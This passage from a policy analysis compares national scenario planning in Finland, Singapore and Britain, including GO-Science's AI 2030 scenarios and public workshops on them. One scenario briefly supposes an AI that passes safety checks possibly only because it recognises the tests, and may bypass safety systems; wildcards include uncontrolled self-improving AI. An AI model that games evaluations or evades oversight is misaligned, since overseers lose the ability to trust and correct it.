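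One of the resolution's eight demands is that the government prepare better for changes brought about by AI, and for uncertainty and continuous crises more generally. In the Eduskunta debate that day, the speaker presenting the committee's reply called preparation for AI necessary and urgent. But the demand includes no deadline, budget or responsible ministry, so a government could claim to have met it by doing almost anything.

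Parliament's demand about timing is more specific. It wants the next set of scenarios about a year before an election, so that parties can use them when they write their manifestos and negotiate a coalition. Orpo's government published its scenarios more than two years after the 2023 election, long after it had agreed its programme. Although no party would be obliged to read them, earlier scenarios would go further than a baseline for departments, because the opposition could work from the same set before it took office.

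The committee also thought systematic estimates of likelihood would make the scenarios more usable. Experts had told it that decision makers struggled to set priorities without them. Britain's GO-Science took the opposite view. The Finnish complaint deserves some weight because it comes from the report's intended readers, but parliament left the point out of its eight demands.

Once parliament adopts a resolution, the government must decide what to do about each demand and report its progress every year. A demand stays in force until the Committee for the Future agrees it is no longer needed. This follow-up is the most unusual part of the Finnish system. A later cabinet can ignore the scenarios, but it must still account for the demands parliament attached to them.

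### Do Finnish ministries plan with the scenarios?

Several ministries told the committee that they use the material in their strategies, risk management and emergency planning. The National Audit Office, Finland's public spending watchdog, found that the reformed process had improved officials' foresight skills, partly because they learned by doing the work, and had spread common practices between ministries.

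Several ministries admitted that they do not systematically link scenarios to budgets or decisions about cuts, and that financial planning still depends largely on information about the past. Some said that their leaders did not require officials to use foresight, so more urgent work took priority. The committee found that foresight was best established where a ministry had built it into a permanent process, and weakest where it was limited to one workshop or a mention in a background paper.

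The government has assigned each driver of change to one or more ministries, which are to keep the analysis up to date and track key indicators on a new digital platform. In her foreword, the report's general secretary, Jaana Tapanainen-Thiess, writes that the scenarios will help officials recognise which path the world seems to be on. But experts asked the committee who would monitor the scenarios, over what period and with which measurements. Until the government settles these questions, officials cannot use the indicators to tell which scenario is unfolding.

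Tapanainen-Thiess also calls the work an opening for discussion about possible futures. Experts judged it a good tool for coordination inside government, but thought the public and organisations without foresight skills would find it hard to use.

### Singapore's national scenarios

Singapore's scenario work began in the late 1980s, when its defence ministry started experimenting with Shell's methods. In 1995 the government created a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister. The office became the Strategic Policy Office in 2003 and set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, a small team that studies long-term and unfamiliar risks, in 2009. Since 2015 the centre has belonged to the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, which coordinates policy across ministries.

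Every few years the central team works with ministries on a new set of national scenarios. Senior officials and ministers discuss them, and each ministry works out what they mean for its own plans. Agencies also write narrower scenarios on single subjects such as climate change, so the national set serves as a shared baseline. Most public descriptions of this process come from officials who ran it, so they are better evidence of how it is meant to work than of how often scenarios have changed budgets.

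Long-range scenarios give little warning of a particular shock, as the SARS epidemic showed in 2003. In 2004 Singapore's government began a programme called Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, in which analysts search large amounts of information for early signs of trouble. The government now uses scenarios as one foresight tool among several.

Singapore's full national scenarios are confidential, but outsiders know some of the older ones in outline, notably two from 1997. In "Hotel Singapore", people treat a prosperous country as a convenient place to stay and feel little loyalty to it. In "A Home Divided", social divisions split the country. The Centre for Strategic Futures also publishes essays on emerging issues, but these do not reveal which scenarios ministries have to plan for.

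This secrecy extends to AI. An outsider cannot tell whether the current national scenarios cover AI R&D automation, or how much progress in AI they assume. In May 2025 the government released the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for AI safety drawn up with an international group of scientists, and in January 2026 it issued a governance framework for AI agents. Neither document sets out alternative national futures.

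Secrecy can be justified because it lets officials write frankly about a war between neighbours or the failure of a government policy without causing a diplomatic incident or a panic. But governments can sometimes be frank in public. Finland published a scenario containing a "fascist Russia" despite sharing a long border with Russia. Publication also lets independent experts point out omissions, as they did in Helsinki.

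### Singapore's two national conversations

The Singaporean public has taken part in large exercises of a different kind. Our Singapore Conversation began in 2012, a year after the governing People's Action Party won its lowest share of the vote since independence. Heng Swee Keat, then education minister, led it, and some 47,000 people took part in more than 660 sessions over about a year. The organisers asked what sort of country people wanted in the long run, which is closer to the first step of backcasting than to scenario planning. They grouped the answers under five aspirations: opportunities, purpose, assurance, spirit and trust.

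Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched Forward Singapore in June 2022. Its final report appeared in October 2023, by which time the government had counted more than 200,000 participants. Wong presented the results as a renewed social compact covering education, jobs, care for the elderly and help for the less well off. He became prime minister in 2024.

These numbers are far larger than Finland's 300 participants, but they are not directly comparable because Forward Singapore counted people it reached through surveys and public events as well as those who took part in long discussions. A Finn in a group of eight probably had more time to speak than a Singaporean in a session of 70. A clear advantage of large numbers is that many more citizens know the exercise took place.

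### What changed because the public took part

In August 2013, as Our Singapore Conversation ended, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong announced compulsory health insurance that would cover everyone for life, including people who were already ill. He also promised less finely graded scores for the examination that children take at the end of primary school. The government presented the changes as a response to participants' concerns about the cost of health care and the pressure of school.

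After Forward Singapore, the government introduced temporary payments of up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months for people who lose their jobs involuntarily. It had long resisted anything resembling unemployment benefit. The payments would also help in several of the futures that AI planners worry about, although the government did not need an AI scenario to justify them.

There is still no proof that the conversations gave the public influence over policy. After the 2011 election, the government had strong reasons to spend more on health care whether or not it held a conversation. It also chose the topics, summarised what people said and decided which requests to accept. The conversations may have changed the order or speed of reforms more than their direction. No public evidence suggests that they altered the national scenarios, and participants did not have a current set to criticise.

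Finland put its dialogues much closer to the scenarios, in the same project and the same publication, but nobody has identified a scenario, an uncertainty or a recommended action that changed because of them. The clearest result is that a dissatisfied parliament demanded better use of dialogues next time. Finns outside government influenced the cycle more through the expert hearings and their elected representatives than through the dialogues.

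Finland's Report on the Future has outlasted many changes of government since 1993. The obligation to report to parliament and a committee with members from both government and opposition explain this better than public involvement does, because the dialogues included only a few hundred people and most voters have never heard of them. Singapore's experience can't show whether public involvement helps scenarios survive political change, because the same party has governed throughout.

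## Britain's first AI scenarios, 2023

In 2023 a small British team had about six months to develop scenarios for AI alone, whereas Finnish officials had spent years on national scenarios covering everything from Russia to migration. The British government was preparing to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and wanted an account of where the technology might go. The resulting report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), describes five versions of 2030. Its stated purpose was to let departments explore the uncertainties consistently and align their policies, so it already contained the idea of a shared baseline.

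### Experts who could not agree

The team worked from April to September 2023 and consulted more than 70 experts for the scenarios and for a companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). Both cover frontier AI, which the government defined as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

The experts disagreed too much for a single forecast to be useful. Their estimates for the arrival of AGI ran from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The UK government also warned that many people who claimed AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. The team could hardly avoid consulting such people, because outsiders knew little about the models companies were building. Of the 29 outside experts GO-Science thanks by name, six worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. None of the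 29 is listed as representing a trade union or consumer group.

The acknowledgements also list 20 government bodies that contributed, from the Treasury and the intelligence agency GCHQ to the Food Standards Agency. The Department for Work and Pensions, which would pay benefits to people who lost their jobs to AI, is not among them.

### From 27 uncertainties to 32 futures

Workshops and desk research produced an initial list of 27 uncertainties, which the team grouped into five critical uncertainties. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

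| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight | A first AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, constraints and access | Big technology companies control access, and chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers run models with less computing power |
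| Safety | Safety measures work and keep pace with the technology | Safety measures lag, but some critical systems use AI anyway |
| Level and distribution of use | AI is part of daily life and people feel positive about it | Businesses offer few attractive AI products and people feel negative about AI |
| Geopolitics | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, and conflict disrupts supply chains |

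GO-Science called these pairs an "unrealistically binary simplification" needed to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Each extreme also combines several developments. High capability, for example, includes both self-improvement and the ability to act in the physical world, so a system that could do AI research but not control a robot has no obvious place on the scale.

The five pairs of outcomes give 32 (2⁵) combinations. The team used morphological analysis to test every outcome against every other, and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13.

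The report does not list the 19 combinations that the team struck out, but it does record which outcomes the experts thought belonged together. The following example uses those judgements to illustrate how the team could have eliminated a combination. Imagine a world with high capability, open access, low use, little international cooperation and safe systems. Anyone can run a first AGI, governments are pulling in different directions, and most people avoid AI, yet safety measures work reliably. The experts thought less safe systems were a better fit with each of the other four outcomes:

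- With high capability, safety work and regulation tend to fall behind.
- With open access, developers are dispersed and hard to regulate.
- With low use, the likely explanation is that people do not trust AI to be safe.
- With little cooperation, countries are less likely to agree on safety processes.

If the safety outcome changes from more safe to less safe, all four conflicts disappear. The result is the outline of Unpredictable Advanced AI, one of the five published scenarios.

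The team cannot have treated the experts' pairings as strict rules. The experts thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because big companies were the most likely to make rapid progress, yet the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combines high capability with open access. GO-Science wanted its scenarios to stretch policymakers, which is a good reason to keep some unlikely pairings. But deciding which combinations are too implausible takes judgement, and nobody outside the project can check that judgement without a list of what the team rejected.

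Experts then voted on the 13 candidate scenarios to help choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. They were judging which futures were worth exploring, so a scenario's selection doesn't indicate how likely it is.

### Five versions of 2030

The team turned the five combinations into narratives and replaced the either-or outcomes with scores from 1 to 5. These are the scores GO-Science gave, where a high score for access means that AI is open:

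| Critical uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Unpredictable Advanced AI begins with a conflict that disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025. Open-source researchers respond by working on systems that need less computing power. In the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and complete long tasks on their own. The big companies catch up within a few weeks, but by then malicious users also have the tools. Cyber-attacks hit infrastructure and public services, and by 2030 intelligence services learn that terrorists are using AI to develop biological weapons. Academics use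 the same agents to discover vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

In AI Disrupts the Workforce, shortages of data centres and good training text push companies towards narrow systems that do particular jobs well. AI also learns to control robots and vehicles. Employment falls, especially in fields such as accounting, IT and transport, and the public turns against AI. The systems behave as their operators expect, so the scenario scores 5 for safety despite rising unemployment and poverty. A government focused on preventing technical failures would have missed the main problem.

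In the AI "Wild West" scenario, many suppliers, some in authoritarian states, offer moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud, foreign states steal trade secrets, and the authorities struggle with the number of cases. New digital businesses make up for some of the jobs that AI eliminates.

The scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" comes closest to transformative AI. A big company launches a system that it calls AGI, which can work on one task for days or weeks. Businesses become more productive, and some employers shorten the working week. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or behaves well only because it recognises the tests. By then, people and businesses depend on AI so heavily that pausing its use would be difficult. Some of the experts thought this implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible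 enough to plan for.

In AI Disappoints, persistent errors delay several prominent systems, and investors withdraw so quickly in 2025 that they cause a brief financial crisis. Money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. Most jobs stay the same, but the government loses its hope that AI would fix stagnant productivity.

Different scenarios would be most urgent for different parts of government. The intelligence agencies would worry most about Unpredictable Advanced AI, the police about AI "Wild West", and the Treasury about AI Disrupts the Workforce or AI Disappoints. This variety makes it harder for a department to dismiss the whole set as irrelevant to its work.

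The set of scenarios also has some gaps. No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, and neither of the two with open access scores above 2 for safety. GO-Science accepts that open-source developers can help find biases and faults, but a department cannot use the set to test a policy in a world where that works well.

The team kept some more radical events out of the scenarios and wrote them up as ten "wildcards", two for each critical uncertainty, which planners can use as sudden shocks. In one, a leading company's models are leaked. In another, an AI system improves itself repeatedly until it exceeds all humans at every cognitive task. GO-Science thought these events possible but unlikely by 2030. Of the five scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge comes closest to them. Its AI system may be capable of rapid self-improvement, but existing safety mechanisms have so far held it back.

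### Leaving British policy out

All five scenarios are policy-off, meaning that the British government introduces no new regulations or programmes in them. This would be useful to, for example, a minister who wanted to license every company that trains a very large AI model.

In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the licence covers the company that matters most. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, it misses the breakthrough, which open-source developers make by combining smaller systems. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, it covers the right companies but does nothing for people who lose their jobs. In AI "Wild West", many suppliers are abroad and could ignore it, and in AI Disappoints, it adds costs to an industry that is already losing investors. The minister learns that how well licensing works depends heavily on who develops the most capable AI.

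Under this rule, all five futures assume that the British government does nothing to influence AI before 2030, which GO-Science itself calls implausible. A scenario without British policy is a reasonable starting point for a test, but a poor description of the world in which a department will have to operate. An official who forgets this could overestimate how bad things are likely to get.

It is also hard to say which policies count as "new". The government launched an AI Safety Institute at the November summit, after the team had drafted the scenarios, so a department using them afterwards had to decide for itself whether the institute existed in these futures. The narratives also included some government action. The safety checks in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge resemble an example elsewhere in the report, where government and leading laboratories have agreed on checks and guardrails.

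### No favourable future

GO-Science left out any scenario that was largely benign or favourable. Most of the experts believed that a good outcome would require government intervention, so a favourable scenario would have had to include the kind of policy the team had excluded. A "vision of a positive AI future", separate from the five scenarios for stress-testing, lists possible benefits such as personalised education, faster drug design and more free time, but does not explain how Britain might reach that future.

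This reasoning makes the scenarios consistent, but it also builds in the disputed belief that competition and ordinary commercial caution would not be enough to make AI turn out well. None of the scenarios shows a future in which they are enough. The experts may be right, but scenarios are supposed to let officials examine such opinions.

The scenarios may also favour caution. The main drawback of a strict rule is that it can delay or prevent benefits, which is clearest in a world where AI would otherwise have gone well. Officials who test the rule only in troubled worlds will see more of the harm it prevents than of the benefits it delays or blocks. The narratives do include vaccines, cheaper goods and shorter working weeks, which reduces the bias. But the 32 members of the public who discussed the scenarios still found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and GO-Science thought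 the scenarios' design had probably contributed to this.

The British scenarios did not include a good future, so departments that wanted to try backcasting had to write their own. South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios had given people a good future to debate, Flight of the Flamingos, and Finland's scenarios include one called World of Cooperation. GO-Science gave departments step-by-step instructions for backcasting, but it also acknowledged that people disagree about how open AI should be, how fast it should develop and who should benefit. Two departments could therefore follow the same instructions towards different goals, even though the project was meant to align their policies.

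### Actions for every scenario

GO-Science looked for actions that would help in all five futures and identified three "low regret" areas:

- reducing bias in AI models;
- improving people's skills and awareness so that they can use AI safely;
- strengthening international collaboration.

These aims are sensible but give limited guidance. Improving skills looks useful in every scenario, though the skills needed differ. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, Britain needs people who can adapt open-source models. In AI Disappoints, it needs data and software engineers who can make AI work with old computer systems. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the concern is that people will lose skills they would need if someone had to switch the AI off. An education minister with a fixed training budget would still have to choose which scenario to prioritise.

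The case for international collaboration depends partly on which scenarios the team chose. All five have weak or middling cooperation, so more of it would, unsurprisingly, improve every one. A scenario with strong cooperation might have revealed some disadvantages, such as slow decisions or rules that suit other countries better than Britain. Collaboration is probably still worth pursuing, since fraud and open-source models cross borders easily.

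Low-regret options can still be expensive, and GO-Science did not estimate the cost of any of the three. The findings that apply to only some scenarios may be more useful, because officials can use them to decide what to watch. For example, if small developers begin to catch up with the big companies, rules that cover only a model's original creators will no longer be enough. And if AI becomes deeply embedded in the economy, companies will need a way to recall a dangerous model, which they would have to design well in advance.

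### Haste, then delay

GO-Science acknowledged that, because the team worked so quickly, it might have missed evidence or perspectives, parts of the scenarios could soon become dated, and the set might not suit every question about AI policy. The team based its charts of AI adoption in 2030 on the narratives, not on a quantitative study, so the charts illustrate the scenarios but don't provide figures that a finance official could use in a budget.

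The team finished in time for the summit. On 25 October 2023 the UK government published *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the event. The accompanying paper on future risks included short versions of the five scenarios, and in it the government promised that the full report would follow "shortly". The full report is dated January 2024, but the government did not add it to the discussion paper's web page until 28 April 2025, 18 months after the promise.

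The update log on that page does not include a reason for the delay. The general election and change of government in July 2024 do not explain why the report had not appeared earlier that year. Publication mattered less to officials, who could use the scenarios internally, and GO-Science later said departments had used them widely. People outside government had the short versions but not the account of how the team had narrowed 32 combinations to five, so they could not easily challenge its choices.

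The delay also undermined one of the report's most practical features. For each scenario, the team had described turning points in 2025 that would lead towards it, such as a chip shortage, a breakthrough in model design or the collapse of AI investment. These were the closest the report came to signposts, and they would have been most useful before 2025 began, but the public could not read them until a third of the year had passed. The backcasting template was also out of date, because its columns ran from "Now" to "Next year" and only then to 2025.

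## What the public said about the British scenarios

Besides consulting experts, GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to run workshops on its five scenarios for 2030 with 32 members of the public. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on data and AI policy, supported the project. GO-Science wanted to learn what risks and opportunities people saw in each scenario, how plausible they found it, and what they thought would have to change for AI to turn out well.

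### Two workshops and four factors

Thinks recruited people in three places and looked for a mix of backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each person attended one workshop in person and another online. The first workshop began with what participants already knew about AI. Facilitators then asked how important four factors were for the future of AI in Britain:

- **Safety:** how likely a system is to make mistakes or be misused.
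- **Capability:** how many kinds of task a system can complete. A more capable system is also more accurate and needs less human oversight.
- **Use:** how many kinds of people and organisations use AI.
- **Constraints:** anything that could slow AI development, such as strict laws or limited access to data and powerful computers.

These are simplified versions of four of the five critical uncertainties. They omit geopolitics, so participants did not rank international cooperation. The scenarios leave out new British rules, but GO-Science added regulation to the constraints so that participants could discuss laws at this stage.

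Facilitators then presented the five scenarios using summaries and illustrative material. They explained that the scenarios focused on what could go wrong without new regulation, and reminded participants throughout the session that better futures were plausible. Participants discussed each scenario, then returned to the four factors to see whether their priorities had changed.

In the online workshop, participants checked the researchers' account of what they had said, picked out the most important risks and opportunities, and discussed who should do what about them. Thinks recorded the sessions, and a notetaker entered each small group's discussion into a grid, which researchers searched for common themes. This kind of analysis can show which concerns people have and how they reason about them, but not how many people in Britain share those concerns.

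### What people meant by safety

Participants agreed that safety mattered most, and saw constraints largely as a way to achieve it. They wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, but worried that more useful systems would also reach more people who wanted to misuse them. They would have started with safety and moved slowly towards greater capability and wider use.

The definitions made this result likely. Facilitators described a safer system as more reliable, better understood and appropriately used, which hardly anyone would oppose. Capability included needing less human oversight, which many people would consider a drawback. A harder question would have asked what people would give up for safety, for example how long they would wait for a new cancer drug so that the AI that designed it could be tested more. At least one participant accepted a trade-off, saying that "we may lose some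 use" but people would trust AI more.

Participants also seem to have had a broader idea of safety than the researchers, since technical safety alone can't explain their reactions. AI Disrupts the Workforce scores highest for safety, but participants disliked it because so many people lose their jobs. AI Disappoints and Advanced AI on a Knife Edge have equal safety scores, yet participants were comfortable with the first and frightened by the second.

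### Risks and benefits in the five scenarios

These were the main reactions to each scenario:

| Scenario | Benefits | Worries | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Medical advances from faster data analysis | Serious accidents and misuse | Largely plausible, and some thought it had already begun |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Easier tasks and possible economic growth | Job losses and inequality | Inevitable, including the public backlash |
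| AI "Wild West" | Help with everything from shopping to detecting heart attacks | Fraud, dependence on AI and loss of skills | Somewhat plausible if government regulates badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Advanced assistants and safer driverless cars | Loss of human autonomy, cyber-attacks and data misuse | Mixed views |
| AI Disappoints | Avoids the main risks of the other scenarios | Money and effort wasted on AI | Divided between memories of past hype and faith in continued progress |

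Participants found the risks more tangible than the benefits. They expected older people to struggle most with new skills and digital services, and big companies to receive most of the gains. In the AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario, some could not see how the economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend.

Participants had voiced more concern than interest or excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios were not the only source of this pessimism. But the material could have strengthened their fears and supplied some of the details. GO-Science notes that participants took some of their examples of benefits, such as better medicine and more free time, from the material. They probably took some of their examples of risks from it too.

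Small differences in how the scenarios were described could have affected what participants said. In its executive summary, GO-Science describes the most advanced system in the Knife Edge scenario as possibly too general to evaluate across all its uses, but in its summary of the public's views, it says the system may be able to "bypass safety systems". One participant feared that AI would get smarter than people and "bypass security". This participant may have been repeating the more alarming description, if facilitators used it.

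A framing effect occurs when the way a subject is presented changes how people respond to it. Reminding participants that better futures are possible is a weak remedy, since it gives them nothing to picture. Thinks could have measured the effect by giving half of the small groups an additional, favourable scenario and comparing their discussions with those of the other groups. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the imbalance came from the scenarios.

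### The least bad future

Participants preferred AI Disappoints because it did not frighten them. "Society is still here, and jobs are still here," one said.

This does not mean they wanted AI to fail. They had also said they wanted to avoid a future in which AI was too weak to bring meaningful benefits, and some would have relaxed the constraints in AI Disappoints to get more out of the technology. The alternatives they were offered involved terrorism, unemployment, widespread fraud or a possible loss of control. GO-Science lists AI Disappoints last, so if facilitators kept to that order, it would have come as a relief after four gloomier futures.

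Participants may also have underestimated the harm in this scenario. They identified wasted resources as the main risk, rather than the financial crisis or stagnant productivity. Slow growth is harder to picture than a terrorist attack, and participants had only summaries of the scenarios.

The preference has since become harder to act on, because investors did not abandon AI in 2025 as they do in the scenario. GO-Science reported in its 2026 update that capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. People liked the scenario largely because they could recognise the society in it and still expect to have a job, and officials can still learn from that.

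### Why participants turned to government

Participants held government and regulators responsible for keeping AI safe and protecting jobs. They wanted government to stop companies from making employees redundant, to retrain people whose jobs AI had replaced, and to fund the support through taxes. They also expected companies to follow the rules and be open with the public, schools and universities to update what they taught, and individuals to learn about AI for themselves.

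The design encouraged people to turn to government. The scenarios contain no new British policy, so the government's absence was hard to overlook when facilitators asked which organisations should act.

However, people who have seen no scenarios express similar views. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, 70 per cent of whom wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. Even so, the survey makes it less likely that the British demand for government action came only from the scenarios. A scenario about mass unemployment could still have contributed a good deal to the more specific demand to prevent redundancies.

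### What the 32 people could change

Participants could prioritise risks, judge plausibility and suggest actions, but they did not choose the critical uncertainties or the five futures that received a full narrative. Experts had helped make those choices before the public discussed the scenarios.

The workshops influenced GO-Science's conclusions. Two of its twelve key findings report what the public thought about safety and responsibility. But its advice on the public's priorities, fears and hopes focuses on communication. It suggests that policymakers consider how to explain their safety measures, build public confidence and perhaps publicise successful uses of AI in public services. The advice is sensible, but it treats the public mainly as an audience for policy.

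GO-Science says the participants were not the "informed citizens" that a full deliberative process would have produced. It thought two workshops had got people past "knee-jerk reactions", but accepted that the process was faster and smaller than ideal. Experts told GO-Science that much larger deliberation would be needed to inform AI safety systems and regulation. The workshops were useful for finding out what worried people, but they offer much less guidance on how much growth or medical progress the public would give up to reduce those worries.

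### A longer dialogue about AI skills

The research company Ipsos ran a much longer dialogue with a slightly larger group for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The 45 participants spent about 13.5 hours in five online workshops over four weeks. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes their discussions of AI in the home, leisure, work, education, transport and healthcare, and of the skills people would need in 2, 5 and 10 years.

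Participants received a glossary and, for each area of life, a summary card and a short profile of a fictional person. Specialists gave presentations, and participants could question both the information and the choice of topics. The Thinks participants had summaries of the scenarios, but GO-Science did not claim to have briefed them as thoroughly.

More information did not remove the framing problem. The GO-Science scenarios were troubling, but some Ipsos cards were just as strongly positive. One compared AI in education to "a personal tutor for every student", and another AI in recruitment to "a super-efficient assistant". The invented people had more mixed experiences. Brian, for example, a 75-year-old who wants to see his doctor, has to answer questions on an online system and cannot speak to anyone.

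Participants accepted that AI was here to stay, and most did not expect to need more skills to use it within ten years. They still wanted human oversight, regulation and help for people whose jobs were at risk, much as the Thinks participants had. People made these demands whether the material was gloomy or cheerful, so framing alone is unlikely to explain them. The Ipsos group differed in that many wanted a regulator outside government.

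In a survey for the same project, only 28 per cent of the public felt confident using AI in daily life, but the dialogue participants were generally confident. Seaman and her co-authors think the two groups differed because the participants equated skill with getting the result they wanted from an AI product, while the survey also asked about risks, ethics and privacy.

### Scenarios drafted with the public

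Ipsos gave participants a larger role in making scenarios. Its researchers turned the discussion of each area of life into a timeline and a narrative, partly modelled on the format of the GO-Science scenarios. But each area had only one expected future, so the results are closer to forecasts than to scenarios and are of little use for stress-testing.

Participants expected little change in home devices over the next two to five years. One thought AI would take five to ten years to become intelligent enough to handle doctors' appointments and prescriptions by webchat. People who aren't given contrasting futures to consider may well assume that technology will keep improving at a familiar pace.

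Seaman, Douglas and Radukic (2026), in the stakeholder report of *AI Skills for Life and Work*, describe three-hour workshops in which 105 people, including employers, employees and AI specialists, then assessed whether the public's drafts were feasible and helped to finalise them. Ipsos had consulted the public before most of these specialists, whereas GO-Science had done the reverse, but neither let the public decide the final version.

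In their final session, participants had an imaginary £100 to spend on AI policies. The researchers drafted ten options from earlier discussions and gave each an illustrative price, and participants could change or add options. The ten options cost £241 in total, and even the five cheapest cost £101, so no group could afford more than four. Participants therefore had to make the kind of choice that the Thinks ranking had not required. However, a new regulator cost £18 and grants for businesses to train staff cost £32, so a group might have picked the regulator partly because it was cheaper.

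Most participants supported AI policies that would benefit the majority of people, particularly in education and healthcare. Some thought training was a better use of money than tax breaks for AI developers.

It is hard to find an effect of the dialogue on government policy. Ipsos ran the dialogue in 2024, but the report did not appear until January 2026, with a notice that the findings did not represent government policy. The summary report of *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) combines the dialogue with surveys and other research and ends with questions for policymakers, such as how to support AI skills from primary school onwards. A one-year update to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes an ambition to train 10 million workers. Dialogue participants had wanted more training, but this is weak evidence of the dialogue's influence,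 because people from industry had wanted it too and the government had its own reasons to encourage the use of AI.

### A Swiss assembly that chose its own issues

In November 2025, the EPFL centre held a four-day citizens' assembly with 40 people, selected by weighted random draw from survey respondents who had volunteered. Participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, identified eight groups of issues and reduced them to five. They then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

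On average, participants viewed AI more favourably by the end, so learning about AI does not necessarily make people more afraid of it. But here too, the organisers had chosen the information. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised the assembly, gave the introductory talk and another presentation the next day. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject may not notice what a speaker has left out.

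The assembly was regional, and its published method doesn't include scenarios. Belgium's foreign ministry organised a national citizen panel on AI during the country's presidency of the EU Council (FPS Foreign Affairs, 2024). An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Scotland, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event with 99 people, mostly from organisations with an interest in AI. Its main recommendation to the British government, quoted in The Living Library's *Governing The Future*, was a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society.

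### When the public should enter

The case for involving people earlier is that the choice of critical uncertainties limits what everyone discusses afterwards. The Thinks participants were concerned about loneliness, lost skills and dependence on AI, but none of these was a critical uncertainty. In 2026 GO-Science acknowledged that its revised uncertainties still did not explicitly focus on social impacts such as loneliness and job quality. If the team had held a workshop before settling its list, it might have given these subjects more weight.

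Scenario writers also have to anticipate how the public will behave. GO-Science now thinks trust could be among the most important factors in how widely people adopt AI. Members of the public can explain what would make them refuse to use it, although what they say in a workshop may differ from what they later do. There is also a democratic argument for consulting them. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out ways to include the people AI affects in decision-making.

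The first argument against involving the public early is that the subject is technically difficult. Ipsos participants were often unsure whether a product used AI and tended to confuse AI with other technologies. The Swiss assembly worried that AI was developing too fast for politics to keep up, but none of the five issues it chose was about how quickly AI might advance. If the public alone had chosen the uncertainties for the British scenarios, it might well have left out whether small developers could catch up with large ones, which matters a great deal for regulation.

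GO-Science had only about six months to develop its scenarios, which is another objection to public deliberation, but deliberation about AI need not take years. The Swiss organisers published their report three months after the assembly. Recruitment and the survey took additional time, but a team could do that work while experts gathered evidence.

People who join at the start may also depend heavily on what the organisers tell them. This is a serious problem, but the Thinks workshops showed that involving people later does not solve it. Organisers could reduce it by inviting speakers who disagree with one another and publishing the briefing material so that outsiders can check it for bias.

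The disagreement is partly about which decisions the public should make. Experts are better placed than the public to judge whether open-source developers could match the largest companies, but not to decide whether losing a career matters more than getting a new medicine sooner. GO-Science could have used both kinds of judgement without adding a workshop. Thinks could have held the first of its two workshops while the team was still working from its list of 27 uncertainties, and asked people which consequences of AI were missing. It could have held the second once the scenarios were drafted, and asked who would gain or lose in each, which was unclear in Finland's scenarios. GO-Science could then have published the changes people requested and its response to each.

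## Britain's revised scenarios of 2026 as a shared baseline

GO-Science published its revised AI scenarios on 15 June 2026, basing them on desk research, expert workshops and peer review. It did not repeat the public workshops of 2023. The public appears only in opinion surveys that the team consulted and in discussion prompts, including one for officials on how citizens would read the scenarios. Experts had told GO-Science in 2023 that AI regulation would need much larger public deliberation, so dropping the public workshops was a step backwards.

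GO-Science was more ambitious about how departments would use the set. In her foreword, McLean hopes it will become a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking" and make long-term planning more consistent.

### Who made the set

GO-Science names nine people in the project team, including three leaders. They came from GO-Science, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

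The team relied less on AI companies than the 2023 team did. GO-Science lists 16 outside experts, about half of them from universities and only one, Shane Legg, from Google DeepMind, down from six in 2023. As before, nobody on the list represents a trade union or consumer group.

Officials from 13 government bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, attended the scenario workshops. The Department for Work and Pensions is again not among them, which is odd because the team had just made job losses a separate uncertainty. The department may have contributed through the Future of Work Unit, a cross-departmental team inside DSIT, but GO-Science does not mention it.

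### Six uncertainties on five-point scales

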